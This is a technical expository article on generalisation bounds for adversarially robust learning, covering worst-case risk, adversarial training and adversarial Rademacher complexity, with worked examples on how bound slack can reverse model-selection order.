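# Using generalisation bounds to guide model selection in robust learning

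## Worst-case risk and what a bound on it promises

Robust learning aims to produce machine learning models that keep working when somebody tampers with their inputs, or when the data in use differ from the training data. A classifier that labels photographs correctly may fail once an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. Another may do well on average but fail on one rare kind of photograph. Generalisation bounds, a tool from learning theory, are relevant to such failures. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's error on new data, using only the training data and facts about the model or its training.

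Suppose an engineer has trained several classifiers, with different architectures and different degrees of protection, and must choose the one that will fail least under attack. Training error is not enough to decide, because a classifier can do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a standard image network that correctly classified about 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Later methods narrowed the gap, and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports their accuracy as around 80% in training and 60% on test. If every classifier came with an upper bound on its error under attack, the engineer could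 compare the bounds, though it is not obvious that this would work.

### Risk under three kinds of adversary

Take a model f, an input x with its correct label y, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y), which in the simplest case is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of f is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution D that generates the data. Nobody knows D, so what one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples:

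$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The difference R(f) − R_n(f) is the generalisation gap.

Worst-case risk is a model's expected loss when an adversary makes the most harmful change to the data that a stated range allows. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general case as the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. They trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many newspapers a vendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Training a model to minimise worst-case risk is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The risk depends on the range chosen, and work on robust classifiers mostly uses three ranges.

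The most familiar adversary perturbs single inputs. It sees the finished model and may move each x to any x′ within a distance ε, the perturbation radius:

$$\tilde R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The norm determines what counts as a small change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel separately. The empirical robust risk is the average of the same maximum over the training examples, and the robust generalisation gap is the worst-case risk minus the empirical robust risk. In the case Yin and colleagues cite, this gap is about 49 percentage points.

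A different adversary moves the whole distribution, on a budget. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of turning example z′ into example z. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average cost of the cheapest plan for turning one into the other, as if they were heaps of earth. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary choose any distribution P within distance ρ of the true one:

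$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad W_c(P,D)=\inf_{M}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\,c(z,z').$$

Here M runs over all the plans for moving D onto P. Because ρ limits an average, the adversary can move a few examples far if it moves the rest little. If the cost is distance and ρ is 0.1, it may shift every example by 0.1, or shift one example in ten by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. It can also produce inputs that D would never generate, which an adversary that only reweights existing examples cannot do.

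Reweighting is still the right picture when the worry is a rare subgroup. Suppose the data are a mixture of m known groups with distributions P₁ to P_m, and the adversary may choose the proportions. A weighted average never exceeds its largest member, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one group:

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of this kind by pasting birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so this gap could not be seen in the training data.

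### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training tries to minimise empirical robust risk directly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat this as choosing weights to minimise the largest loss that perturbations can cause. At each step, the trainer searches for a perturbation of the current examples that raises the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed examples.

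The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed range if it has strayed out, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}),y)\big),$$

where Π_ε is the pulling back. PGD finds a bad perturbation, not necessarily the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same loss every time, which is reassuring, though they grant that isolated worse points may exist. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the true worst case is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the common piecewise-linear kind. This matters for bounds. A theorem about worst-case risk has the true maximum on its right-hand side, and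 anyone who puts in the PGD value instead gets a number that may be too low to be a ceiling at all.

### The standard bound, symbol by symbol

The best-known bound of this type goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, for a loss between 0 and C, it runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class F,

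$$R(f)\;\le\;R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(H)+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The risk is at most the sum of the training error, twice the Rademacher complexity, and a confidence term. S is the training sample. F is the set of models that training could have produced, such as all networks of a given shape with weights below a given size, and H is the set of loss functions obtained from those models.

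Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise:

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(H)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

Toss a fair coin for each training example and write σᵢ = +1 or −1. Look through the class for the function whose losses line up best with the tosses, note the score, and average over many rounds of tossing. A class with a single member scores zero, because its losses have no way to follow the coins. At the other extreme is a class that can produce any pattern of mistakes on the sample. It can put a loss of 1 on every +1 and a loss of 0 on every −1, which scores one half on average. Doubled, that is 1, and the bound then amounts to "error at most 100%" or worse. Large neural networks can come close to this, since many of them can fit random labels. (Bartlett and Mendelson's own definition carries an extra factor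 of two and an absolute value, so constants from different papers are not comparable until the definitions match.)

The confidence term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For mistakes counted as 0 or 1, with δ = 0.05 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it is 1.8 percentage points. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases it only to 2.6 points. Sample size has a much larger effect. With the 56 images of waterbirds on land, the same formula gives a confidence term that alone is 54 points. The term is identical for models trained on the same data with the same δ, so it doesn't affect how the bound ranks them.

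"With probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the draw of the training sample. If one repeatedly drew fresh samples of n independent examples, the inequality would hold for every model in the class in at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. With δ = 0.05, the phrase does not mean that the model is right on 95% of inputs or that 95% of models satisfy the bound. Because the guarantee covers every f at once, the engineer can look at the data, pick any model in the class for any reason, and still rely on the inequality for that model.

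The bound has the same form for perturbed inputs. Yin and colleagues replace each loss with its maximum over perturbations within radius ε, then bound the worst-case risk using the empirical robust risk and the complexity of the maximised losses. Other robust bounds include a third term for robustness, alongside training error and complexity.

### Choosing by the whole sum

Using such a bound to choose a model is an old idea, which Vapnik called structural risk minimisation in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The method arranges models in nested classes, each containing the one before, such as networks with more and more hidden units or looser limits on the size of the weights. It finds the model with the lowest training error in each class, then keeps the one with the lowest "guaranteed risk", which is the training error plus the complexity penalty of its class. If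 three classes reach training errors of 20%, 8% and 1%, and carry penalties of 5, 10 and 30 percentage points, the sums are 25%, 18% and 31%. The method therefore chooses the model from the middle class, even though the largest class has the lowest training error.

Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, is one way to do this. Vapnik reported that on a postal database of handwritten and printed digits, a network trained only to reduce its training error misclassified 5.1% of test digits, compared with 4.1% for a version with a special form of weight decay. This result supports limiting capacity, but it is weaker evidence for the numerical bound, because Vapnik gives the error rates and not the guaranteed risks that would have led to the choice. Sagawa and colleagues adapted the idea to groups by adding to each group's training loss a penalty inversely proportional to the square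 root of the group's size, so that training puts more emphasis on small groups.

*Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, showed that any estimate of risk that is rarely too low can serve as the score, provided a small term is added for the number of classes compared. Each class has an expected penalty and a gap between the risk of its best model and the lowest possible risk. The expected risk of the chosen model exceeds the lowest possible risk by little more than the sum of these two quantities, for whichever class makes that sum smallest. Small penalties therefore give a strong guarantee. Bartlett and Mendelson likewise wrote that the success of the method "critically depends on how well the error bounds match the true error".

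### Tightness and ordering

That last remark runs two virtues together. A bound is tight if it lies close to the risk. It orders correctly if the model with the lower bound is also the model with the lower risk. Choosing needs only the ordering. Here are three invented models with two invented bounds on their robust error:

| Model | True robust error | Bound P | Bound Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 75% |
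| B | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 55% |

Bound P is 50 points too high for every model, which makes it a very poor estimate of the error, but selecting the model with the lowest value still picks A, the best of the three. Bound Q is closer to the true error for all three models, yet selecting by it picks C, the worst. This happens because Q's slack, its distance above the true error, falls from 45 points for A to 5 for C, and that 40-point difference is larger than the 20-point difference in their true errors. In general, a bound ranks the better of two models first only if its slack for that model exceeds its slack for the other by less than the difference in their true errors. Serious candidates often lie within two points of each other, and then slack that varies by three points can be enough to cause the wrong choice.

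Tightness still matters because if the slack never exceeds t, the chosen model can be at most t worse than the best one, whatever the order of the rest. This guarantee is useful when t is 2 points but not when it is 50. The theorem of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi therefore gives no useful guarantee for Bound P, since adding 50 points to every score weakens the guarantee by 50 points, even though it doesn't change which model is chosen.

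Tight bounds are hard to obtain for large networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the class of models is rich enough relative to the sample, a bound computed only from the training set and the trained model cannot be tight for every training method and every distribution. Any such estimate must miss the true error by about 12 percentage points or more in a sizable share of cases. The result does not rule out bounds that are tight for a particular training method on particular kinds of data, and Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues suggest looking for those.

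Many bounds for deep networks are vacuous, meaning that they exceed the largest value the risk can take. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a digit classifier will err less than 500% of the time. This holds for every classifier, including one with random weights, so it rules nothing out. Gastpar and colleagues use a lower threshold and call a bound vacuous once it allows an error no better than guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes. A vacuous bound may still vary between models in a way that helps rank them. Adding 200 percentage points to Bound P would push all three values above 100%, but A would still come first.

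A generalisation bound proves that the risk lies below a ceiling, but not that a lower ceiling goes with a lower risk. When the ceiling is above 100%, the bound is vacuous, and only experiments can support that second claim. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) found almost all existing bounds vacuous on current networks, so it compared complexity measures by how well they ranked more than 10,000 trained models. The evidence since then is mixed. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) offers bounds on ordinary error that stay below 100% for many public networks and recommends them for model selection, while *Position* (2025) reports that popular measures often reverse their trends after harmless changes to training.

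## How worst-case risk splits into three terms

Linear classifiers, unlike most models, have a known formula for the worst perturbation of an input. The formula takes one line of algebra to derive, and a complete bound on worst-case risk follows from it. The bound is the sum of the empirical risk on clean data, a complexity term and a robustness penalty. A confidence term is grouped with the complexity term because both account for the finite sample.

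### What the attack does to the margin

The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of w_j x_j over all coordinates j. The margin is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right.

The adversary may change each coordinate by at most ε. Changing x_j by an amount η changes the margin by y w_j η, so the most harmful choice is to move x_j by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. That lowers the margin by ε|w_j|. The coordinates don't interact, so the adversary can do this to all of them at once:

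$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x'\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Yin and colleagues prove this by the same coordinate-by-coordinate argument. The drop is exact, and it is the same for every input. If the attack is measured in another norm, the dual norm of w takes the place of ‖w‖₁.

Many small changes to an input can add up to a large drop in a classifier's accuracy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens in MNIST, a set of 784-pixel digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, but 99% when every pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

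### From the margin to a bound

Counting mistakes gives a loss that jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin crosses zero, and a jump is awkward because a tiny change in margin can have the full effect. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope:

$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\min\{1,\max\{0,\,1-t/\gamma\}\}.$$

It is 1 for margins below zero, 0 for margins above γ, and falls in a straight line between. It is never smaller than the mistake count, and shifting the margin by some amount s changes it by at most s/γ. These two facts give the robustness cost:

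$$\tilde R(w)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\phi_\gamma\big(y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\phi_\gamma\big(y\langle w,x\rangle\big)+\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\gamma}.$$

Here R̃(w) is the robust error. The remaining expectation is an ordinary risk on clean data and no longer involves the adversary, so Bartlett and Mendelson's standard bound applies to it.

Sutherland (2022), in the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, explains why that bound counts the Rademacher complexity twice. The argument uses the average loss on a second sample of n examples in place of the true risk, so the generalisation gap becomes a difference between average losses on two samples from the same source. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change the probabilities, so a coin toss can decide each swap. The tosses turn the difference into two sums of randomly signed losses,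 and each contributes one Rademacher complexity on average. The factor of 3 in the confidence term is also a sum. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, so this gap rarely exceeds its mean by more than √(log(2/δ)/2n). The same limit applies to the Rademacher complexity's deviation from its mean, which the bound counts twice, giving three such terms in total.

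Two steps remain. The complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins, a fact known as the contraction inequality. The lecture slides *Loss minimization* prove it one coin at a time. Averaging over a single coin compares two classifiers, and the difference between their losses is at most 1/γ times the difference between their margins. The complexity of the margins themselves can be worked out directly. Let ‖w‖₂ ≤ W for every classifier in the class and ‖x_i‖₂ ≤ B for every training input. Then

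$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_2\le W}\Big\langle w,\sum_i\sigma_i y_i x_i\Big\rangle=\frac{W}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i y_i x_i\Big\|_2\le\frac{W}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}\le\frac{WB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The equality holds because the best w of limited length points along the sum. The first inequality holds because the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and all products of two different coins in the squared length average to zero.

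Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W,

$$\tilde R(w)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle)+\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\gamma}+\frac{2WB}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

More data shrinks the last two terms, but the robustness term does not contain n. Doubling both w and γ leaves the bound unchanged, as it should, since 2w makes the same predictions as w.

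### Two models and a change of order

Two hypothetical candidate models are trained on n = 10,000 examples, with B = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Model A fits the data better, with an empirical risk of 0.05, but has larger weights, with W = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 6. Model B has an empirical risk of 0.12, with W = 1.2 and ‖w‖₁ = 2.

| Term | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean empirical risk (ramp loss) | 0.050 | 0.120 |
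| Complexity term | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| Confidence term, at δ/2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| **Bound at ε = 0** | **0.174** | **0.212** |
| Robustness cost at ε = 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| **Bound at ε = 0.01** | **0.294** | **0.252** |

Model A has the lower bound without an adversary, but B has the lower bound at ε = 0.01. A's bound starts 0.038 below B's but rises by 12ε, while B's rises by 4ε, so the two are equal at ε = 0.038/8, or about 0.0048. An engineer who selects by this bound would therefore need to fix the perturbation radius before choosing a model.

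### What must be fixed before seeing the data

The confidence term in the table uses δ/2 = 0.025 for each model because the comparison relies on two bounds, one for the class with W = 2 and one for W = 1.2, and either can fail on an unlucky sample. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the two chances (the union bound), so giving each half of δ keeps the total at most 5%. The split increases the confidence term only slightly, since it would be 0.041 without it.

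W should not be set to the measured norm of a trained classifier. The bound allows the sample to be used to choose a classifier within the class, but not to choose the class itself. Setting W from the trained weights uses the sample to choose the class, and the bound may fail on that sample for the chosen class.

The usual remedy is to list classes in advance, say W = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and give the k-th class the share δ/(k(k+1)). These shares add up to δ. The theorem for W = 2 then covers a classifier of norm 1.7. Even the tenth class, with W = 512, has a confidence term of only 0.061 in this example. The margin parameter γ also needs a list fixed in advance. B does not, because the complexity term depends on the actual training inputs. Nor do ‖w‖₁ and ε, because the step that produced the robustness term involves no sampling and so holds for every w and every ε at once.

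These choices can affect which model is selected, even if the classifiers themselves don't change. Suppose the engineer had announced a single class with W = 2 for both candidates. No split would be necessary, but B's complexity term would rise to 0.080, and the order would change at ε ≈ 0.0088 instead of 0.0048.

### Two places for the robustness cost

The bound above adds the full cost ε‖w‖₁/γ to the clean risk. The alternative is to leave the attack inside the loss and measure its effect on the training examples. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, do this by replacing a classifier with a transformed one whose ordinary loss equals the original's worst-case loss. Ordinary learning theory then applies to the transformed class. With the ramp loss, their argument gives

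$$\tilde R(w)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)+\frac{2WB}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where M₁ is a limit on ‖w‖₁ fixed in advance. The first term is now the empirical robust risk, and there is a new complexity term containing ε. It is small because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount. To fit the coin tosses, a classifier can use that shift only when the tosses happen to lean one way, and the sum of n tosses is typically no larger than √n.

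The measured version can be worse by at most the new term, which is only 0.0012 for model A at ε = 0.01, because the attack can raise the empirical risk by at most ε‖w‖₁/γ. It can also be far better, because an example's loss rises by that full amount only if its clean margin lies between ε‖w‖₁ and γ. Suppose A misclassifies 4% of its training examples, has a margin of 0.25 on another 2%, and has margins above 0.56 on the rest. Its clean risk is 0.05, as before. The attack lowers every margin by 0.06, which adds 0.12 to the loss of each example in the 2% and nothing to the loss of the others. The empirical risk therefore rises by 0.0024, whereas the separate term added 0.12.

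A's bound at ε = 0.01 is then 0.178. B's is at least 0.212 however its margins are distributed, so A has the lower bound. The order in the table changed because of how the bound accounts for the attack, and the change had little to do with what the attack could do on this sample.

Khim and Loh also give a version between these two for the hinge loss, which is the ramp loss without its upper limit. It multiplies the separate penalty by the fraction of training examples that still have a positive loss under attack. Setting that fraction to 1 gives essentially the penalty in Wasserstein robust classification, which they call loose whenever a good robust classifier exists.

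The new complexity term depends on how large ‖w‖₁ can be. If the class limits only ‖w‖₂, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d for inputs with d coordinates, and the term becomes εW√d/(γ√n). For model A with 784 pixels, that is 0.011, about nine times the earlier figure. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove a matching lower bound on the complexity, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on d. They recommend penalising ‖w‖₁ for attacks on every coordinate. Experiments by Yin and colleagues agree with this. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on random sets of 1,000 MNIST images. The robust generalisation gap shrank as they strengthened an ℓ₁ penalty, and grew when they enlarged the images from 196 to 784 and then 3,136 pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean length the same.

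Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that an ℓ₁ penalty added to the loss "fails to deactivate in the case of good margin", whereas one inside the loss fades once the model is confident. On MNIST they trained a network successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25, but when they instead added an ℓ₁ penalty to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that the two penalties behave alike for much of training, while the model still fits poorly and most examples sit on the sloping part of the loss, and that careful tuning of the coefficient makes up for a penalty that never switches off. That may be a fair defence of the added penalty as a training method, but it does not help the bound, where the coefficient has to be ε/γ.

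### Beyond linear classifiers

For a linear model, both placements are easy to compute. The separate term takes one sum over the weights, and the measured version requires recomputing n margins. For a neural network, measuring the empirical robust risk means finding the worst perturbation of every training example, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and PGD may return a value that is too low. The separate term requires only an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The product of the layers' weight norms is one such limit, which is easy to compute but often very large.

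Khim and Loh tried to account for the adversary within the loss, using what they call the tree transform. It lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for every path through the network from input to output. A real adversary has to send the same perturbed image down all the paths, so the transformed loss is at least as large as the true worst case. The transformed loss has an explicit formula, but the number of paths grows quickly with the size of the network. Two hidden layers of two units each have four paths, and three hidden layers of 100 units each have a million. Khim and Loh call the computation prohibitive for large networks.

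Their extension to several classes also has a large complexity term. For a linear classifier with K classes, the term becomes 8KWB/(γ√n). With model A's numbers and ten classes, it is 3.2, though the loss cannot exceed 1.

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) derives a bound that applies to many models and losses. Moving every example to its worst permitted perturbation produces a new data distribution, and the ordinary risk under this distribution equals the worst-case risk under the original. The new distribution is unknown and depends on the model, but it lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the original because no example moves further than ε. The worst risk over all distributions within that distance is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The resulting bound is again the clean empirical risk plus a separate term for the perturbation,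 here λ⁺ε, plus complexity and confidence terms. λ⁺ is the smallest penalty per unit of distance at which the adversary gains nothing by moving any training example. It is hard to compute exactly, but if the loss has a limited slope, λ⁺ is at most that limit.

This generality makes the bound much looser. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, the main complexity term is 144WB√d/√n. Model A's two norms are possible only with at least nine coordinates, and with nine the term is 8.6, although the hinge loss of such a classifier cannot exceed 3. The direct calculation for a loss of slope 1 gives 2WB/√n, or 0.04. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose, partly because they take the worst case over the whole Wasserstein ball instead of working out where the adversary moves the examples. In their support vector example, the adversary in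 that ball may also flip labels, with each flip counted as a distance of 1, which the original adversary could never do. The other reason they give is that they measure the class by how many functions it takes to cover it, which is a cruder measure than Rademacher complexity.

One of their findings goes against the linear results. A second complexity term, which depends on ε, eventually shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, whereas the corresponding term of Khim and Loh keeps growing. The second term shrinks because a strong enough adversary makes all models perform about equally badly. But the decrease is guaranteed only once λ⁺ε has reached the largest possible loss, and by then the bound that adds λ⁺ε as a separate term is vacuous.

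### Where the slack comes from

Model A, on the invented sample, shows how slack builds up in the bound. At ε = 0.01, the attack turns no correct training prediction into a mistake, because it reduces margins by 0.06 and the smallest correct margin is 0.25. The empirical robust error is 4%, and the bound with the separate robustness term is 29.4%. The ramp loss accounts for 1 percentage point of the difference, the robustness term for 12, the complexity term for 8 and the confidence term for 4.4. Part of the complexity and confidence terms is real uncertainty about new data. The rest of the difference is slack, which has three main sources.

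The complexity term covers the classifier in the class that generalises worst, which may be very different from the one training found. Yin and colleagues note that the largest gap in a class and its Rademacher complexity agree up to constant factors, so the term is about right for that worst classifier. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settle how much a margin bound for linear classifiers can improve. If a constant fraction of training examples have margins below γ, the order WB/(γ√n) cannot be improved. If none do, the term can fall to roughly the order of (WB/γ)²/n, with a logarithmic factor. For A's numbers, this means about 0.012 instead of 0.04, before constants. The theorem proves only that some constant exists and doesn't give its value, so the improved bound can't be added to the table above and used to compare two models.

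The derivation uses the ramp's Lipschitz constant, 1/γ, in both the robustness term and the contraction inequality. Both steps treat every example as if it were on the slope of the ramp, but only 2% of the invented sample is. The resulting slack affects model selection as well as tightness, because the slack in the robustness term is proportional to ‖w‖₁ and so differs between candidates. It was large enough to reverse the order of A and B.

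The surrogate loss, a ramp loss, counts a correct prediction with a small margin as a partial mistake. This adds only 1 point of slack here, but the amount depends on γ, as do the other sources of slack. Doubling γ halves both the robustness term and the complexity term, but more correct predictions then fall short of the margin, which raises the empirical risk. The best γ differs between models, and an engineer who tunes it separately for each must split δ further to account for the search.

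## Complexity terms based on the size of the model class

A bound that starts from the empirical robust risk needs the Rademacher complexity of the maximised losses. Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh independently introduced this quantity in 2018, and researchers now call it adversarial Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde H)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\frac1n\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)\right].$$

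The adversarial complexity uses the same coin tosses as the clean one, but the adversary perturbs the training inputs separately for each model f in the class. Linear classifiers are still easy to analyse, because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. Yin and colleagues proved that their adversarial complexity is never smaller than their clean complexity. Neural networks have no such formula, and no bound for deep networks appeared until 2026.

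### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail

The usual proof for clean data removes one layer at a time. If the last layer's weights have norm at most M_l, an l-layer ReLU class has at most 2M_l times the complexity of the class with l − 1 layers. Repeating this step down to the first layer, which is linear, gives a bound of order B·2^l·∏M_j/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the maximum norm of the inputs. A later refinement replaced 2^l with √l.

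Each step of the proof assumes that the training inputs are fixed, but the adversary changes them depending on the network. The most harmful image for a five-layer network is generally not the most harmful one for its first four layers. Removing the fifth layer therefore leaves four-layer networks evaluated on images chosen against five-layer ones. Their complexity on these images is not the adversarial complexity of the four-layer class, so the next step cannot be applied.

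A different kind of proof uses a cover, a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. A shorter list means lower complexity. The proof for clean data compares the outputs of two networks on the same input to show that networks with similar weights are close. Under attack, each network receives its own perturbed input, so this comparison no longer works.

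Awasthi and colleagues dealt with this for two-layer networks by analysing the optimal attack directly. With h₁ hidden units and d input coordinates, their bound is of order (B+ε)√(h₁d log n)·M₁M₂/√n. Others replaced the maximised loss with one that is easier to handle, Khim and Loh through their tree transform and Yin and colleagues through a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. Xiao and colleagues correctly object that such proofs bound the complexity of the substitute loss and so do not bound the robust generalisation gap. However, both substitutes are at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so they still give valid upper bounds on worst-case risk. The objection is more serious for a third substitute, the loss under a one-step gradient attack, because one step may miss the worst perturbation.

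### Intermediate adversarial examples

The 2026 proof by Xiao and colleagues gives the two networks a common input again. Let h₁ and h₂ be their losses on one example as functions of the input, and let h̃₁ and h̃₂ be the largest values the adversary can reach. Suppose h̃₁ is the larger, and let x̄ be the input the adversary picks against the first network. Then h₁(x̄) equals h̃₁, while h₂(x̄) is at most h̃₂, because h̃₂ is a maximum. Hence

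$$0\le\tilde h_1-\tilde h_2\le h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x).$$

The input x̄ is the intermediate adversarial example. The proof requires only that x̄ lie within ε of the original input.

In an example with one weight, the functions are 0.1x and −0.1x, the input is x = 1 and ε = 0.1. The adversary can raise the first function to 0.11 by moving x to 1.1, and the second to −0.09 by moving x to 0.9. These maxima differ by 0.20, which is no more than the difference of 0.22 between the functions at the common input 1.1. In general, two such functions with weights w₁ and w₂ differ by at most |w₁ − w₂|(B+ε) under attack and |w₁ − w₂|B on clean data.

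For a deep network, the proof swaps each layer's weights for the nearest matrix on a finite list, one layer at a time, and adds up the changes at the same x̄. The list covers the weights themselves, whereas clean proofs cover the outputs of each layer. This avoids the circular dependence on the attack, but it is expensive. A matrix with h rows and h columns has h² entries, and the length of the list grows exponentially with h². The complexity depends on the square root of the logarithm of that length, which leaves a factor of h. For l layers of width at most h, the result is

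$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde H)\le O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

In the full theorem, h√l appears as √p, where p is the number of weights. The bound therefore grows with both the number of weights and their norms, and the number of weights alone can make it vacuous. For a five-layer network with a million weights, every M_j equal to 1, a margin parameter γ of 1 and 50,000 training images, the theorem's constant for several classes, 48/γ, gives a complexity limit of about 353(B+ε), although the loss cannot exceed 1. Attacks in the ℓ∞ norm add a factor of √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values.

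The bound still improves on earlier ones. For two-layer networks, it is tighter than the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n), which is about 3.3 at 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. It also has no separate multiplier for the number of classes, which affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last layer.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B+ε)∏M_j/√n. Their proof uses a network in which each layer passes on a single number, so the network acts as a linear classifier. A better proof might remove the width and depth factors, but any bound that covers every such network and activation function must keep the product of norms.

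### Eighty-eight trained networks

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 models, using VGG image networks of 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100. Adversarial training used 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and testing used 40. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 they report these errors:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, training | 0% | 0% |
| Clean error, test | 10.45% | 26.34% |
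| Robust error, training | 100% | 0.02% |
| Robust error, test | 100% | 58.92% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 0 points | 58.90 points |

The ordinary network has no robust generalisation gap because it misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets. Selecting for a small gap would pick this useless model, so a complexity term can help only when it is added to the training term.

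Xiao and colleagues attribute the adversarially trained network's large gap to two causes, one of which is that adversarial training produces larger weights. In their comparisons, the product of layer norms, divided by the margin, is consistently higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This agrees with the clean gaps, which are 26.34 points after adversarial training and 10.45 points after ordinary training.

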